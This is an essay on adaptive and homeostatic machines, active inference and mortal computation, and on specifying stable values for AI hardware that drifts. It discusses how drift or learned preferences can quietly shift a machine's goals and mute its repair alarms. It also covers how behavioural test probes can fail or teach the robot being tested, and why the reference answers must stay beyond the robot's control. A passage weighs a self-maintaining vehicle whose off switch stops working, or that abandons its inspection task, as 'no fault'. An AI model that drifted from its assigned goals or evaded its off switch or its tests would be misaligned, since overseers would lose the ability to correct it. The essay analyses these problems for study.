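In one demonstration, three magnets formed a loop. Pushing magnet 1 down moved magnet 2 down, which moved magnet 3 down, and magnet 3 then pushed magnet 1 back up. Ashby reversed the connection from 2 to 3 by hand. The loop now amplified every movement, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When he pushed magnet 1 down again, magnet 2 moved up. The machine had reversed the connection from 1 to 2, which compensated for his reversal.

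A simplified model shows that other settings would have passed too. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the magnets' distances from the centre:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 1.5x₃

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + wx₁

dx₃/dt = −x₃ + hx₂

The switch sets w and the operator sets h. Both start at 1.5, and the operator then changes h to −1.5. Disturbances grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy (λ + 1)³ = −1.5hw. The magnets return to the centre only if −1.5hw lies between −8 and 1. With h at −1.5, they return for any w between about −3.56 and 0.44.

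| Setting w | Effect of magnet 1 on magnet 2 | Response to a small push after the reversal | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (original) | Same direction | Doubles every 1.4 seconds | Steps on |
| −1.5 | Opposite direction | Swings, halving every 2.8 seconds | Stays |
| −3 | Opposite direction, stronger | Swings, halving every 12.6 seconds | Stays |
| 0.3 | Same direction, weaker | Creeps back, halving every 5.6 seconds | Stays |

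The machine would keep whichever of the last three came up first, though they respond to a push in very different ways. It preserves the conditions for its survival, but not any particular behaviour that meets them. It also may not return to its old behaviour after the disturbance passes. If the operator restored h to 1.5, the loop would still be stable with w at 0.3, so the switch would stay there and the original setting would be lost.

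The homeostat would respond the same way if a worn part had reversed the connection. Ashby makes this point with experiments in which surgeons crossed the muscles of a monkey's eye or the nerves to its arm, and the monkey later recovered coordinated movement. He argues that to the cerebral cortex, the muscles and nerves are as much a part of the environment as a lever the monkey pulls. A machine built on this principle compensates for drift in its body and for changes in the world without distinguishing between them.

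### How the goal can move

Ashby could train the machine to keep a particular behaviour. Whenever magnet 2 moved in the same direction as magnet 1, he forced magnet 3 past its limit. The machine gave the forbidden response twice, then moved as he wanted in the next three tests. The behaviour lasted because, under his rule, the magnets could stay within their limits only if the machine behaved this way. If he had stopped enforcing the rule, the machine would have kept the behaviour only until some other disturbance set the switches stepping.

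The goal can also change while the limits stay the same. In another of Ashby's examples, a machine keeps a reading between 0 and 10, and a sensor converts an outside quantity *a* into the reading 5*a* − 20. The machine therefore holds *a* between 4 and 6. If the sensor changes so that the reading is 5*a* + 5, the same machine holds *a* between −1 and 1.

Ashby offers this as a way to control what a machine seeks, but an ageing sensor could have the same effect. Suppose the pipeline vehicle keeps a reading between 4 and 6, and its sensor originally gives 5 for each metre from the pipe. The vehicle stays between 0.8 and 1.2 metres away. If the sensor's sensitivity falls to a third, the same limits keep the vehicle between 2.4 and 3.6 metres away, and it will defend that distance as reliably as it once defended the shorter one. An independent measurement of the distance would reveal the change.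 (Active inference describes goals with preference priors, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and these too depend on what the sensors report.)

### Robots with inverted vision

More than fifty years after the homeostat, Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) applied the idea to single neurons in a simulated robot. Each neuron's connections stayed fixed while its activity was within a permitted range and began to change when it left that range. A program that imitates evolution selected robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons within range.

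Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right vision, so that the steering that had brought them to a light now took them away from it. The robots could no longer reach the lights, and in most cases this drove neurons out of range and set off changes in the connections. After a long period of poor performance, the robots approached the lights again. They also eventually adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors, which are closer to the effects of wear on a real robot.

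### A preference for one of two lights

Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, used the same mechanism to study preference. They define a preference by how strongly the agent is committed to a choice, more than by how often the agent makes it. An experimenter can measure this commitment by trying to disrupt it. A preference should also last without being permanent.

Their simulated robot had two wheels and sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Ten neurons controlled it. Each of the four neurons that were neither sensory nor motor had two permitted ranges of firing rate, 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85. One range belonged to approaching A and the other to approaching B. The connection from neuron i to neuron j changed by

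Δw = η zᵢ p(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the two neurons' firing rates, and η sets the speed of change. The function p is zero inside the permitted ranges, so no change occurs there. Outside them, it pushes the receiving neuron's firing rate towards the nearest range.

During the simulated evolution, the robots faced either one light at a time or a steady light and a blinking one, and had to approach the steady one. The experimenters multiplied a robot's score for approaching the light by a score for keeping its neurons in the range that belonged to that light. They then studied one successful robot in depth with both lights steady, so nothing indicated which it should approach.

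In a run of 100 pairs of lights, the robot always approached one or the other and changed its preference only four times. In two tests, the experimenters stopped its connections from changing, after the 20th pair in one and after the 50th in the other. Both times, the robot kept its current preference for the rest of the run. In another test, they removed the preferred light, A, while the robot was on its way there, and left B in place. In most cases the robot did not go to B, although it had evolved to approach any light that appeared alone.

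The robot's surroundings also affected how often its preference changed. Over repeated runs, it switched between sustained preferences an average of 1.16 times per 100 pairs of lights. When each new pair appeared in the same position relative to the robot, the average fell to 0.25. When the lights never moved, it fell to 0.039 over a similar length of time.

To measure commitment, Iizuka and Di Paolo restored the robot's state from various moments during the long run and tested each state with many arrangements of the lights. From its state at the 20th pair, the robot approached B almost wherever the lights were. At the 25th its choice depended on their positions, at the 50th it nearly always approached A, and by the 95th its choice depended on their positions again. A robot may therefore keep choosing the same light after its commitment has weakened, so a record of its choices would not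 reveal the change.

Iizuka and Di Paolo conclude that the robot's preference is a pattern that its network, body and surroundings sustain together, and that no single part contains it. The pattern changes when the robot passes from a committed state to an open one. They acknowledge that their model leaves out any appreciation of a choice's value, that a single robot can show only that their explanation is possible, and that restoring an earlier state will often be impossible, as it would be on a chip that learns in place and keeps no copy of its earlier state.

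None of these switches involved hardware drift, because the simulated hardware was perfect. The plasticity rule specified every change in the connections, so the switches count as designed learning, even though no feedback had favoured either light.

### Comfortable neurons and a failed task

Neither robot's plasticity rule refers to lights. A robot could in principle drive in circles with every neuron in its permitted range, and its connections would not change. Di Paolo reported that inversion disrupted the neurons "in most cases", so such failures are possible, and he and Iizuka later describe the recovery of behaviour as very likely but not necessary. In the preference study, one or two neurons sometimes stayed in the range for A while the robot was approaching B.

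The main reply is that evolution had linked the two. Robots scored well only if their neurons stayed within range while they approached the light, so failing at the task tended to push the neurons out of range. The link also held when the robots' vision was inverted, which they had not experienced during evolution. This is good evidence of the link in these robots, but a link formed by past selection may not survive every change in the hardware. If ageing shifted the neurons' activity so that they stayed within range during failure, the robot would lose the signal that starts its repairs.

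Iizuka and Di Paolo see a different weakness, that the designers imposed the permitted ranges. They want future robots to form such ranges through their own activity, and so create their own goals. The standard of correctness would then be more truly the robot's own, but the designer would have less assurance that neural stability accompanied success at the intended task.

### Faults judged by history

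Both lights served the robot equally well, so calling a switch from A to B a fault requires some other standard. Similarly, philosophers of biology have long debated what makes a heart that doesn't pump defective and not just different. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains one answer, the causal-role account, which treats any causal role that a part plays within a complex system as a function. A common objection is that this doesn't separate functions from harmful or irrelevant effects, which are causal roles too.

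The selected-effects account defines a part's function by what it was selected for in the past. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. In a machine, a designer's choice can replace natural selection. The pipeline vehicle has a distance controller because engineers wanted close pictures of the joints, so a controller that keeps the camera too far away is faulty.

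Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that a function defined by a part's history concerns only the part's past, not what it now does for the system. For example, two chips could have identical conductances, one through training and the other through drift. They would behave alike, but under a standard based on history, only the first could count as sound.

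Defenders of the selected-effects account, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, reply that only history can distinguish a function from a lucky benefit. If drift happened to steer the vehicle away from a collision, few people would say the drift's function was to avoid collisions.

### Faults judged by self-maintenance

Mossio and colleagues derive functions from the way a system now keeps itself in existence. On their organizational account, a part has a function if three conditions hold:

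- The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
- That organization produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A candle flame maintains itself by keeping the temperature high, vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen, but its components have no functions of their own because they all contribute to a single pattern, the flame. A living cell meets all three conditions. Its membrane keeps substances at the right concentrations, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins that the cell must keep replacing. The standard for whether these parts work correctly comes from the cell itself, which would cease to exist if such parts stopped contributing. Saborido and Moreno therefore treat malfunction as an objective description of biological processes, measured against the organism's own norms.

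The homeostat does not qualify, because it neither makes its parts nor keeps its own power on. Its parts have functions only because Ashby gave them some. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, so applying their account to a machine is an extension. Suppose, though, that the pipeline vehicle could recharge itself and rebuild all its worn parts, and so met the three conditions. The two standards would then disagree about several changes:

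| Change in the vehicle | Judged by its design | Judged by its self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| It stays three metres away, misses joints and has fewer collisions | Fault | Improvement |
| It no longer stops for divers, at no risk to itself | Fault | No fault |
| Its off switch stops working | Fault | No fault |
| It still keeps to one metre, but stronger currents now throw it against the pipe | No fault | Fault |

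Both verdicts in the first row are open to dispute. If the engineers also installed a learning rule to help the vehicle avoid collisions, that rule has done what they designed it to do, while the distance controller has not. We can settle the matter by their intentions only if they ranked safety against inspection. The organizational verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the operators scrap vehicles that miss joints, photographing joints helps a vehicle persist, but only if we count the operators as part of its surroundings and not as an outside judge.

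Mossio and colleagues also allow a system to have several "regimes of self-maintenance", meaning different organizations it can adopt while continuing to exist as the same kind of system. An organism can sometimes compensate for a failed part by moving to a regime that does not need that part. The homeostat's new settings are a simple analogue of a new regime. A vehicle that had given up close inspection could also count as having changed regime. On this account, the idle camera would have lost its function, but nothing would be wrong with the vehicle.

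Reproduction is a problem for the organizational account of functions because reproductive organs do little to maintain the individual that has them. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by extending the self-maintaining organization across generations. Critics reply that this makes functions depend on history, so the objection Mossio and colleagues had raised against selected-effects accounts also applies to their own. Programmed cell death is another hard case because it destroys the cell that contains the mechanism.

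Another criticism is that an earlier theory of the same family treats persistence as the only good, which is a value judgement and not a fact about nature. This criticism is especially strong for a machine people built for their own purposes. The owner of the pipeline vehicle wants inspections, and would not be satisfied with a vehicle that lasted longer by avoiding them.

Some philosophers look for norms in behaviour itself. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, raises the possibility that a habit has an identity beyond the organism's. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat error as a lack of coordination among an agent's goals and its patterns of perception and action. By that standard, a vehicle that lit each joint but then passed too far away to photograph it would be making an error. If it also stopped lighting the joints, its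 actions would be coordinated again and it would no longer be in error, even though it had stopped inspecting the joints.

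## Mortal computers and active inference: preferences stored in a changing body

Ashby fixed the limits of his homeostat in its wiring. Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, replaces such limits with a preference prior. This is a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent acts to bring about. Some agents learn this distribution from experience, so wear in the body can change what they pursue.

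### Goals written as predictions

An agent can't observe the true state of the world directly. In the account that Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) give in *Active inference*, it relies on a generative model, which describes how observations arise:

P(o, s) = P(o | s)P(s)

Here s is a hidden state, such as the pipeline vehicle's real distance from the pipe, and o is an outcome, such as the picture its camera returns. The model contains the probability of each outcome in each state, and the probability of each state before any observation. From a picture, the agent works back to the probable distance. An exact answer usually takes too much computing, so the agent holds an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it to lower a quantity called free energy:

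F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

D measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The last term, called surprise, is large when the outcome has low probability under the model. Lowering F brings the belief closer to the exact answer.

To choose a plan π, the agent predicts the plan's outcomes and compares them with the preference prior P(o | C):

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + expected ambiguity

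It favours plans with a low G. The second term steers it towards places where observations reveal the state clearly.

Suppose the vehicle gets either a close or a distant picture of each joint, its preference prior is 80 per cent close and 20 per cent distant, and no picture is ambiguous. A plan that yields close pictures 75 per cent of the time has a G of 0.007. A plan that yields them half the time has a G of 0.223, and so does a plan that yields them every time. The agent chooses the first plan because its outcomes best match the preferred distribution, whereas an agent that maximised a reward for close pictures would choose the plan that always yields them. Designers who want every joint photographed closely must therefore set the preference near 100 per cent.

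Sajid and colleagues tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares, where it had to find a Frisbee and avoid a hole. When its preference prior made reward about 3,000 times as probable as penalty, the agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100. With no preference between outcomes, it averaged 50, because falling into the hole revealed as much about the lake as finding the Frisbee.

The free energy principle is the much broader claim that anything which stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising free energy. An engineer can build an active inference robot without accepting the principle. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisms reduce their prediction errors in two ways, by updating their internal models and by choosing actions that make the predictions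 come true.

### A computer that must keep itself going

Hinton's mortal computation dies with its hardware. Ororbia and Friston add that a mortal computer must act to keep that hardware working. Their informal definition has five requirements:

- The computer has a boundary and an internal model of its relation to its surroundings.
- It has states that it must maintain to persist, such as a sufficient charge.
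- It regulates these essential variables.
- It carries out inference, learning and selection, each of which lowers free energy.
- Its designers develop the software and hardware together.

The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates inside from outside statistically. Once we know these states, the inside and the outside should give no further information about each other. The blanket's sensory states carry the effects of the surroundings inwards, and its active states carry the system's effects outwards. For the pipeline vehicle, these might be its sonar readings and thruster movements.

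Inference, learning and selection differ in what they change and how quickly:

| Process | What changes | Timescale | Example in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Activity | Fast | Its estimate of the distance to the pipe |
| Learning | Stored parameters | Slower | How strongly currents usually push at a joint |
| Selection | Structure | Slowest | Which connections its chip keeps |

Each process depends on the others. The vehicle can't estimate its distance well with the wrong parameters, and it can't learn the right parameters with an unsuitable structure. All three processes respond to the effects of hardware drift, although the drift itself does not follow the slope of free energy.

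Selection could make drift permanent. Ororbia and Friston point out that on chips whose circuits imitate neurons, a connection that has decayed far enough is effectively gone, and they treat this as a simple way to remove redundant connections. The same process could remove a useful connection that faded through ageing, and an engineer could then no longer restore it just by correcting for the fading.

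Ororbia and Friston divide mortal computers into three classes. A homeostatic computer reacts when a reading departs from a stored set point. An allostatic computer also changes its set points before an expected need, for example by raising its target charge before a long dive. An autopoietic computer also repairs and reproduces itself.

An allostatic machine is harder to diagnose than a homeostatic one because its set points are meant to move. An operator who found a changed set point would have to work out whether the machine had adjusted it in anticipation of something or the stored value had drifted. An autopoietic machine may eventually replace every part, including the parts that make replacements. Its organisation, meaning the relations between its parts, is supposed to persist, so comparing the parts with the originals would reveal little about whether the machine was sound.

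The theory also identifies a system's preferences with the states it characteristically returns to. Ororbia and Friston acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the free energy principle starts from existence, so if something remains distinct over time, we can describe it as acting to remain so. We can't use that description to check for drift. If the ageing pipeline vehicle settled three metres from the pipe and survived there, that distance would become characteristic of it and so count as its preference.

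### What exists so far

Ororbia and Friston name five existing examples of mortal computers: the homeostat, a network of metal threads, small robots made of frog cells, computing fungi, and brain organoids. The metal threads, studied by the cyberneticians Gordon Pask and Stafford Beer, grew between electrodes in an iron solution wherever current flowed, and dissolved when it stopped. The network rearranged itself when the experimenters changed the pattern of current, and its old structure grew back when they restored the old pattern. The longer a network had been stable, the faster it returned, so the material itself retained a trace of its past.

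The list includes borderline cases. The homeostat meets all five requirements only if its wiring counts as a model of its surroundings, and Ororbia and Friston concede that the fungi's model is hard to specify. A year later, Kleiner found that mortal computation still had no constructive definition. The biological examples repair themselves because their cells do, so nobody had to engineer that ability.

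Evidence that living networks follow the free energy principle is also indirect. Yaron and colleagues describe an experiment in which cultured neurons responded less to a frequent stimulus and more to a rare one, as expected of a system that predicts its input. Fatigue could explain the weaker response but would not by itself explain the stronger one.

Chips that imitate neurons do not yet qualify as mortal computers by Ororbia and Friston's own standard, because they don't regulate anything they need to survive. As a first step, the two researchers sketch a simulated agent that must find charging points before its battery runs out. They specify its parts and the quantity it should minimise, but report no results. Their survey includes no electronic device that learns in its own materials, keeps itself charged and rebuilds its worn parts.

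### Preferences that follow experience

Working active inference agents are mostly ordinary software, and some already learn their preferences. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, call their method Pepper. The agent first learns a model of its world from random actions. The experimenters then freeze the model's weights and let the agent act in a series of episodes. After each episode, it updates a count for every kind of state or reward signal that it has met:

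new count = old count + α × observation

The learning rate α sets how much each observation adds to an outcome's count. On average, the agent's preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count. The preference influences what the agent does in the next episode, and so which outcomes it counts.

Agents that learned preferences over states came to move within a small section of a frozen lake when it stayed the same, and they grew more confident in those preferences. When the experimenters kept rearranging the lake, the agents stayed uncertain and kept exploring. Sajid and colleagues value this flexibility because designers often can't write a suitable reward in advance. They also note that learned preferences may conflict with objective goals, as in kleptomania. They explain that an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it can achieve, even if an outside observer would score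 them poorly.

### How a worn thruster becomes a preference

Suppose the pipeline vehicle uses this rule with a learning rate of 1. Its counts are 8 for close pictures and 2 for distant ones, which gives a preference of 80 per cent close and 20 per cent distant. A thruster then wears, and half the vehicle's pictures are close and half distant, whatever it tries. The last two columns give D, the mismatch between these outcomes and the preference.

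| Pictures since the wear began | Counts | Learned preference | Mismatch with learned preference | Mismatch with fixed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 2 | 80% and 20% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 18 and 12 | 60% and 40% | 0.020 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 58 and 52 | 53% and 47% | 0.0015 | 0.223 |

The thruster works no better after 100 pictures than after the first, but more than 99 per cent of the mismatch has gone. If the vehicle used a persistent mismatch as its signal to call for repair, the signal would fade while the fault remained. With a fixed preference, the mismatch would stay at its full size.

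Suppose an engineer replaces the thruster after the hundredth picture. The vehicle could again take 80 per cent of its pictures from close up, but it now aims for 53 per cent. This learned preference is entrenched. Even if the engineer made the vehicle take 80 per cent of its pictures from close up, it would need another 490 pictures before the preference reached 75 per cent.

Several assumptions produce this outcome. The vehicle counts every picture equally, whatever caused it. Its counts have no upper limit, and nothing pulls them back towards their original values. No better action is available while the thruster is worn. The next table shows what happens when the designers change the counting rule but leave the thruster worn.

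| Counting rule | Preference for close pictures after 100 pictures | Eventual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 53% | 50% |
| Learning rate of 0.1 | 65% | 50% |
| Initial counts of 800 and 200 | 77% | 50% |
| Each count also moves a tenth of the way back to its original value after every picture | About 65% | About 65% |
| No change in the counts | 80% | 80% |

Slower learning and larger initial counts only delay the loss. The pull towards the original values limits it, much as a leak limits the gain of an adaptive controller. Holding the counts fixed prevents the loss, but is a drawback if the world has changed and the body has not. If sand had buried half the joints, a vehicle with a fixed preference might keep wasting energy trying to take close pictures that were no longer possible.

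A more discriminating vehicle would estimate why a picture was distant before counting it. When Sajid and colleagues swapped the Frisbee and the hole in the nine-square lake, the active inference agent recovered after one attempt because its model included both layouts and it could infer which one it was in. The comparison agents had to unlearn what they had learned, and one of them took longer after each swap because its old counts had built up. A vehicle whose model included a worn thruster might similarly attribute the distant pictures to wear and leave its preference unchanged. Like the self-modelling robots, it would need test movements to choose between possible causes.

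Learned preferences can also change by chance when the hardware is perfect. Suppose many healthy vehicles start with counts of 8 for close pictures and 2 for distant ones, and each takes close pictures with exactly the probability it currently prefers. An early run of distant pictures lowers a vehicle's preference for close ones, which makes further distant pictures more likely. The average preference across the fleet stays at 80 per cent, but the vehicles eventually settle at different values, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. An operator who found one vehicle at 65 per cent could not conclude that its thruster had worn.

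Even a preference that no learning rule changes has to be stored somewhere. Suppose two phase-change memory cells store the 8 and the 2 as conductances, and the first has a drift exponent of 0.07 and the second 0.03. A day later, the stored preference has fallen from 80 to 72 per cent. The vehicle would then aim for 72 per cent close pictures and register no mismatch when it achieved that. To detect the drift, it would need another record of the preference.

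### Doubts about the physics

These calculations require only a counting rule and a worn part, but Ororbia and Friston's larger claims depend on the free energy principle. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues question the principle's physical assumptions in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022). They examined some of the simplest systems to which it might apply, in which effects are proportional to their causes and random noise disturbs each part.

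Aguilera and colleagues found that a Markov blanket exists only under narrow conditions, even if the inside and outside never affect each other directly. Suppose the water affects a sensor, and the sensor affects a chip that retains traces of past readings. Those traces can give information about the water that the sensor's present reading does not. The conditions also require a symmetry between perception and action that the researchers consider highly unusual in living things.

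A second problem, according to Aguilera and colleagues, is that the argument's step from physics to inference treats the change in a system's average state as if it were the average of the changes in its states. The two generally differ, because a system's history of interactions with its surroundings affects how it changes.

In a comment, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa accept that the absence of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and work out when one does arise for an important family of systems. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), Friston and colleagues describe whole histories instead of momentary states. Once the sensor's entire history is given, the chip's traces of earlier readings add no information about the water. This answers much of the objection about boundaries, but it does not show that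 a particular chip will infer anything useful.

The dispute matters for engineering because Ororbia and Friston use the principle to argue that a mortal computer will approach the minimum energy use that physics allows for its computations. If the principle holds only under special conditions, a designer would have to show that a device meets them before expecting this benefit. Computing where the weights are stored saves energy whether or not the principle applies.

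### Living things that change their own norms

Di Paolo, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer object on different grounds in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). They defend the enactive approach, which holds that living things make sense of the world through their own activity. They argue that the free energy principle assumes a steady state, in which the probabilities of a system's conditions stay the same. But a living thing's variables, constraints and even the laws that govern its behaviour can change over its history, and its norms can change with them.

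In the worn-thruster example, the vehicle's counts can change, but its list of outcomes always contains close and distant pictures. Suppose a self-rebuilding vehicle replaced its battery with a solar panel. It would then need light to survive instead of charging points, and the list of preferred outcomes that its designers wrote at launch might not include light.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer also object to equating a Markov blanket with the boundary that a living cell makes for itself. A blanket is a statistical relation between variables, whereas a cell's own processes produce its membrane and depend on it. Ororbia and Friston link the two closely, describing a cell as producing itself by maintaining its blanket, "i.e., cell membrane".

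Their theory partly answers the charge that it can't describe change. Selection can change a system's structure as well as its settings, and allostasis can move its set points. They also describe homeorhesis, in which a system returns to a course of development rather than to a fixed condition. The description in terms of histories also helps, because it does not require a steady state. It is still disputed whether a single measure, free energy, can govern changes in the variables that define it.

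Ororbia and Friston would welcome some independence in such machines, and suggest that one might even be able to "break its own rules". They leave open whether engineers can design essential variables that help align a machine's values with human ones. If Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer are right, choosing good variables at launch would not be enough, because a machine that truly produced itself could later depend on different ones.

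## Ways to specify stable values for hardware that keeps changing

An imaginary care robot helps an elderly man at home. Its battery stores 1,000 watt-hours when new, and its designers set it to accept any safe request that uses up to 10 per cent of a full charge. Bringing the laundry up from the basement uses 70 watt-hours, or 7 per cent, so the robot does it. Three years later the battery stores only 500 watt-hours. The same trip would now use 14 per cent of a full charge, so the robot refuses.

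Did its values change, or its circumstances, or its hardware? The refusal alone cannot settle this, because each kind of change could produce it:

| What changed | Full charge (watt-hours) | Laundry trip (watt-hours) | Share of a full charge | Limit the robot applies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 10% | Accepts |
| The battery aged | 500 | 70 | 14% | 10% | Refuses |
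| A thick new carpet doubled the cost of the trip | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 10% | Refuses |
| The stored limit drifted | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 5% | Refuses |

A technician can tell these causes apart by draining the battery from full to measure its capacity, measuring the energy used on the laundry trip, and offering the robot larger and larger tasks until it refuses. In this case the capacity has halved, but the trip's energy use and the limit are the same as at launch, so the hardware has changed and the robot still applies its original rule.

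Whether the robot's values changed depends on what the designers wanted to keep stable. If they wanted it to spend at most a tenth of its charge on one errand, its values haven't changed. If they wanted the man to have help with any errand of up to 100 watt-hours, the robot no longer does what they intended. If they set the limit to keep 260 watt-hours in reserve for emergencies, the refusal serves no purpose, because the trip would leave 430 watt-hours. Someone has to choose one of these aims before a test can show whether the robot still meets it.

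### Unchanged parameters

The strictest specification fixes everything the robot has stored:

|θᵢ(t) − θᵢ(0)| ≤ δ for every parameter i

Here θᵢ(0) is a parameter's value at launch, θᵢ(t) is its value at time t, and δ is the largest permitted change. On digital hardware δ can be zero, and an engineer can check that the values haven't changed by comparing two files. On an analog chip, δ has to be larger than the error in reading the weights.

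The care robot can meet this specification and still refuse to do the laundry, because the specification covers only parameters, and the battery is not one. It also leaves out worn motors, dirty sensors and ageing amplifiers.

The specification forbids some changes that the robot needs. To apply a limit of 10 per cent of a full charge per errand, the robot has to store an estimate of its battery's capacity. If that estimate must stay at 1,000 watt-hours after the real capacity has fallen to 500, the robot will keep accepting errands of 100 watt-hours, which now take 20 per cent of a full charge. It would then be breaking the designers' rule even though its parameters and answers were the same as at launch.

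This specification would also forbid useful repairs such as retraining, which works by changing weights. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) describes simulations of a control network that stores its weights in memristors, components that hold a value as a resistance. After 24 hours of drift in phase-change memory, the network performed 1.4 to 1.6 times worse. In a separate test of component failures, retraining restored most of the lost performance as long as no more than about 10 per cent of the components had failed.

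Research on continual learning, which aims to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones, suggests a softer version. In elastic weight consolidation, a method that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, a penalty discourages change in each parameter according to its importance for earlier tasks. As a specification, this becomes

Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ(t) − θᵢ(0))² ≤ δ

where Fᵢ is the estimated importance of parameter i. The robot may then move freely in directions that hardly affect the old tasks. But the estimates come from data on those tasks, so a behaviour that was missing from the data gets little protection. They also describe the hardware as it was at launch, and ageing can make a once unimportant parameter matter.

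Both versions require reading every parameter and having a lasting record of the launch values. A machine that learns in place does not keep such a record.

### Unchanged answers on a fixed test set

An operator can test behaviour instead. The specification then consists of a fixed list of requests, called probes, with a reference answer to each and a tolerance ε:

|p(t) − p(0)| ≤ ε

Here p(t) is the share of probes the robot answers correctly at time t. This specification allows parameter changes that don't affect the answers, and repairs that restore the answers in a different way.

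The result depends on how the operator describes the requests. In the table, "yes" means that the robot accepts, as it did at launch.

| Probe | Aged battery | Thick carpet | Drifted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring up the laundry | No | No | No |
| Do a task that takes 70 watt-hours | No | Yes | No |
| Do a task that takes 7% of a full charge | Yes | Yes | No |

A test set of only named errands would reveal all three changes but not show which one had occurred. The robot with the aged battery would pass a set of only percentages, although the man now gets less help. Using all three kinds of probe identifies the cause, provided the operator measures the energy and capacity independently. If the operator took the capacity from the robot's own outdated estimate, the percentages would be wrong too.

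The test can still miss behaviour that the probes don't cover, and it rules out good learning that changes a reference answer. Suppose the man has a hip operation and his physiotherapist wants him to fetch light objects himself. The robot learns to encourage him and declines some requests it used to accept. The test set from launch would count each of these refusals as an error.

### The number of probes

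Suppose that the robot accepted 95 per cent of suitable requests at launch, and the operator wants to know if the rate falls to 90 per cent. The robot's answers vary, so a short test could easily show a fall by chance or miss a real one. The usual approximation for the number of probes is

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the original rate and p₁ is the rate to detect. The factor 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.90, the square roots are 0.218 and 0.3, the bracket comes to about 13.6, and n is about 185. The operator would raise the alarm if the robot accepted 169 or fewer of the 185 requests. An unusually high count, 182 or more, would also be a warning, since the robot might have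 become too willing to agree.

| Fall to detect | Independent probes needed |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 53 |
| 95% to 90% | 185 |
| 95% to 94% | 3,932 |

If a robot were tested weekly for a year, it would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if it had not changed. Reducing that chance to about 5 per cent, with the same power in each test, would require raising the number of probes to about 378 a week.

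The probes also have to be independent. If the operator writes five versions of each request and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5, each probe provides a third as much information as an independent one, and the test needs 555 probes instead of 185.

A change of five percentage points is also far too large for some behaviours. For example, the robot should almost never ignore a call for help after a fall. To be 95 per cent confident that it ignores fewer than one call in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 probes with no failures. An average over all requests could stay at 95 per cent even if the robot stopped responding to these calls.

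Checking the hardware can be much quicker. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, propose testing a memristor network in service with one specially designed input. Their test looks for a shift in the distribution of the network's outputs. Compared with existing methods, it needs up to 10,000 times fewer inputs and finds up to 24 per cent more of the faults. The method suits a network with fixed weights, because learning could also shift the outputs, and it does not measure how often a care robot will agree to a request. An operator could use it for frequent checks while learning is off, and run the long behavioural test only when the quick one raises an alarm.

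### Probes that teach

A test can change the robot that it measures. Suppose that the robot's acceptance rate has fallen to 90 per cent. The operator runs the 185 probes and tells the robot the right answer after each, and each correction moves its acceptance rate 1 per cent of the remaining way towards 100. After k probes, the rate is

100 − 10 × 0.99ᵏ per cent

By the end of the test, it has risen to 98.4 per cent. The average over the whole test is 95.4 per cent, so the operator would probably conclude that nothing had changed. The test has repaired the behaviour it was meant to measure, but only for requests like those in the test.

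Withholding the answers does not always prevent this, because some learning rules, such as Hebbian learning, need no feedback. The robot may also learn from how a test ends. If the testers save energy by cancelling each errand as soon as the robot agrees, a robot that estimates energy use from experience may conclude that errands use almost no energy. Letting it finish the errands would avoid this error, but at an average of 25 watt-hours each, 185 errands would take more than nine full charges of the aged battery and wear it further.

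Switching learning off during the test is safer where the hardware allows it. Phase-change memory drifts even with learning off, so the operator would have to keep the test short. Nobody can switch off plasticity in a living culture without interfering with the cells. With a digital robot, the operator can avoid the problem by testing a copy and then deleting it.

### Who keeps the reference answers

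The reference answers, the tolerance and the measuring instruments together form the external reference, so the robot must not be able to alter any of them. Storing them outside the robot is not enough if the people who keep them adjust them to match its behaviour.

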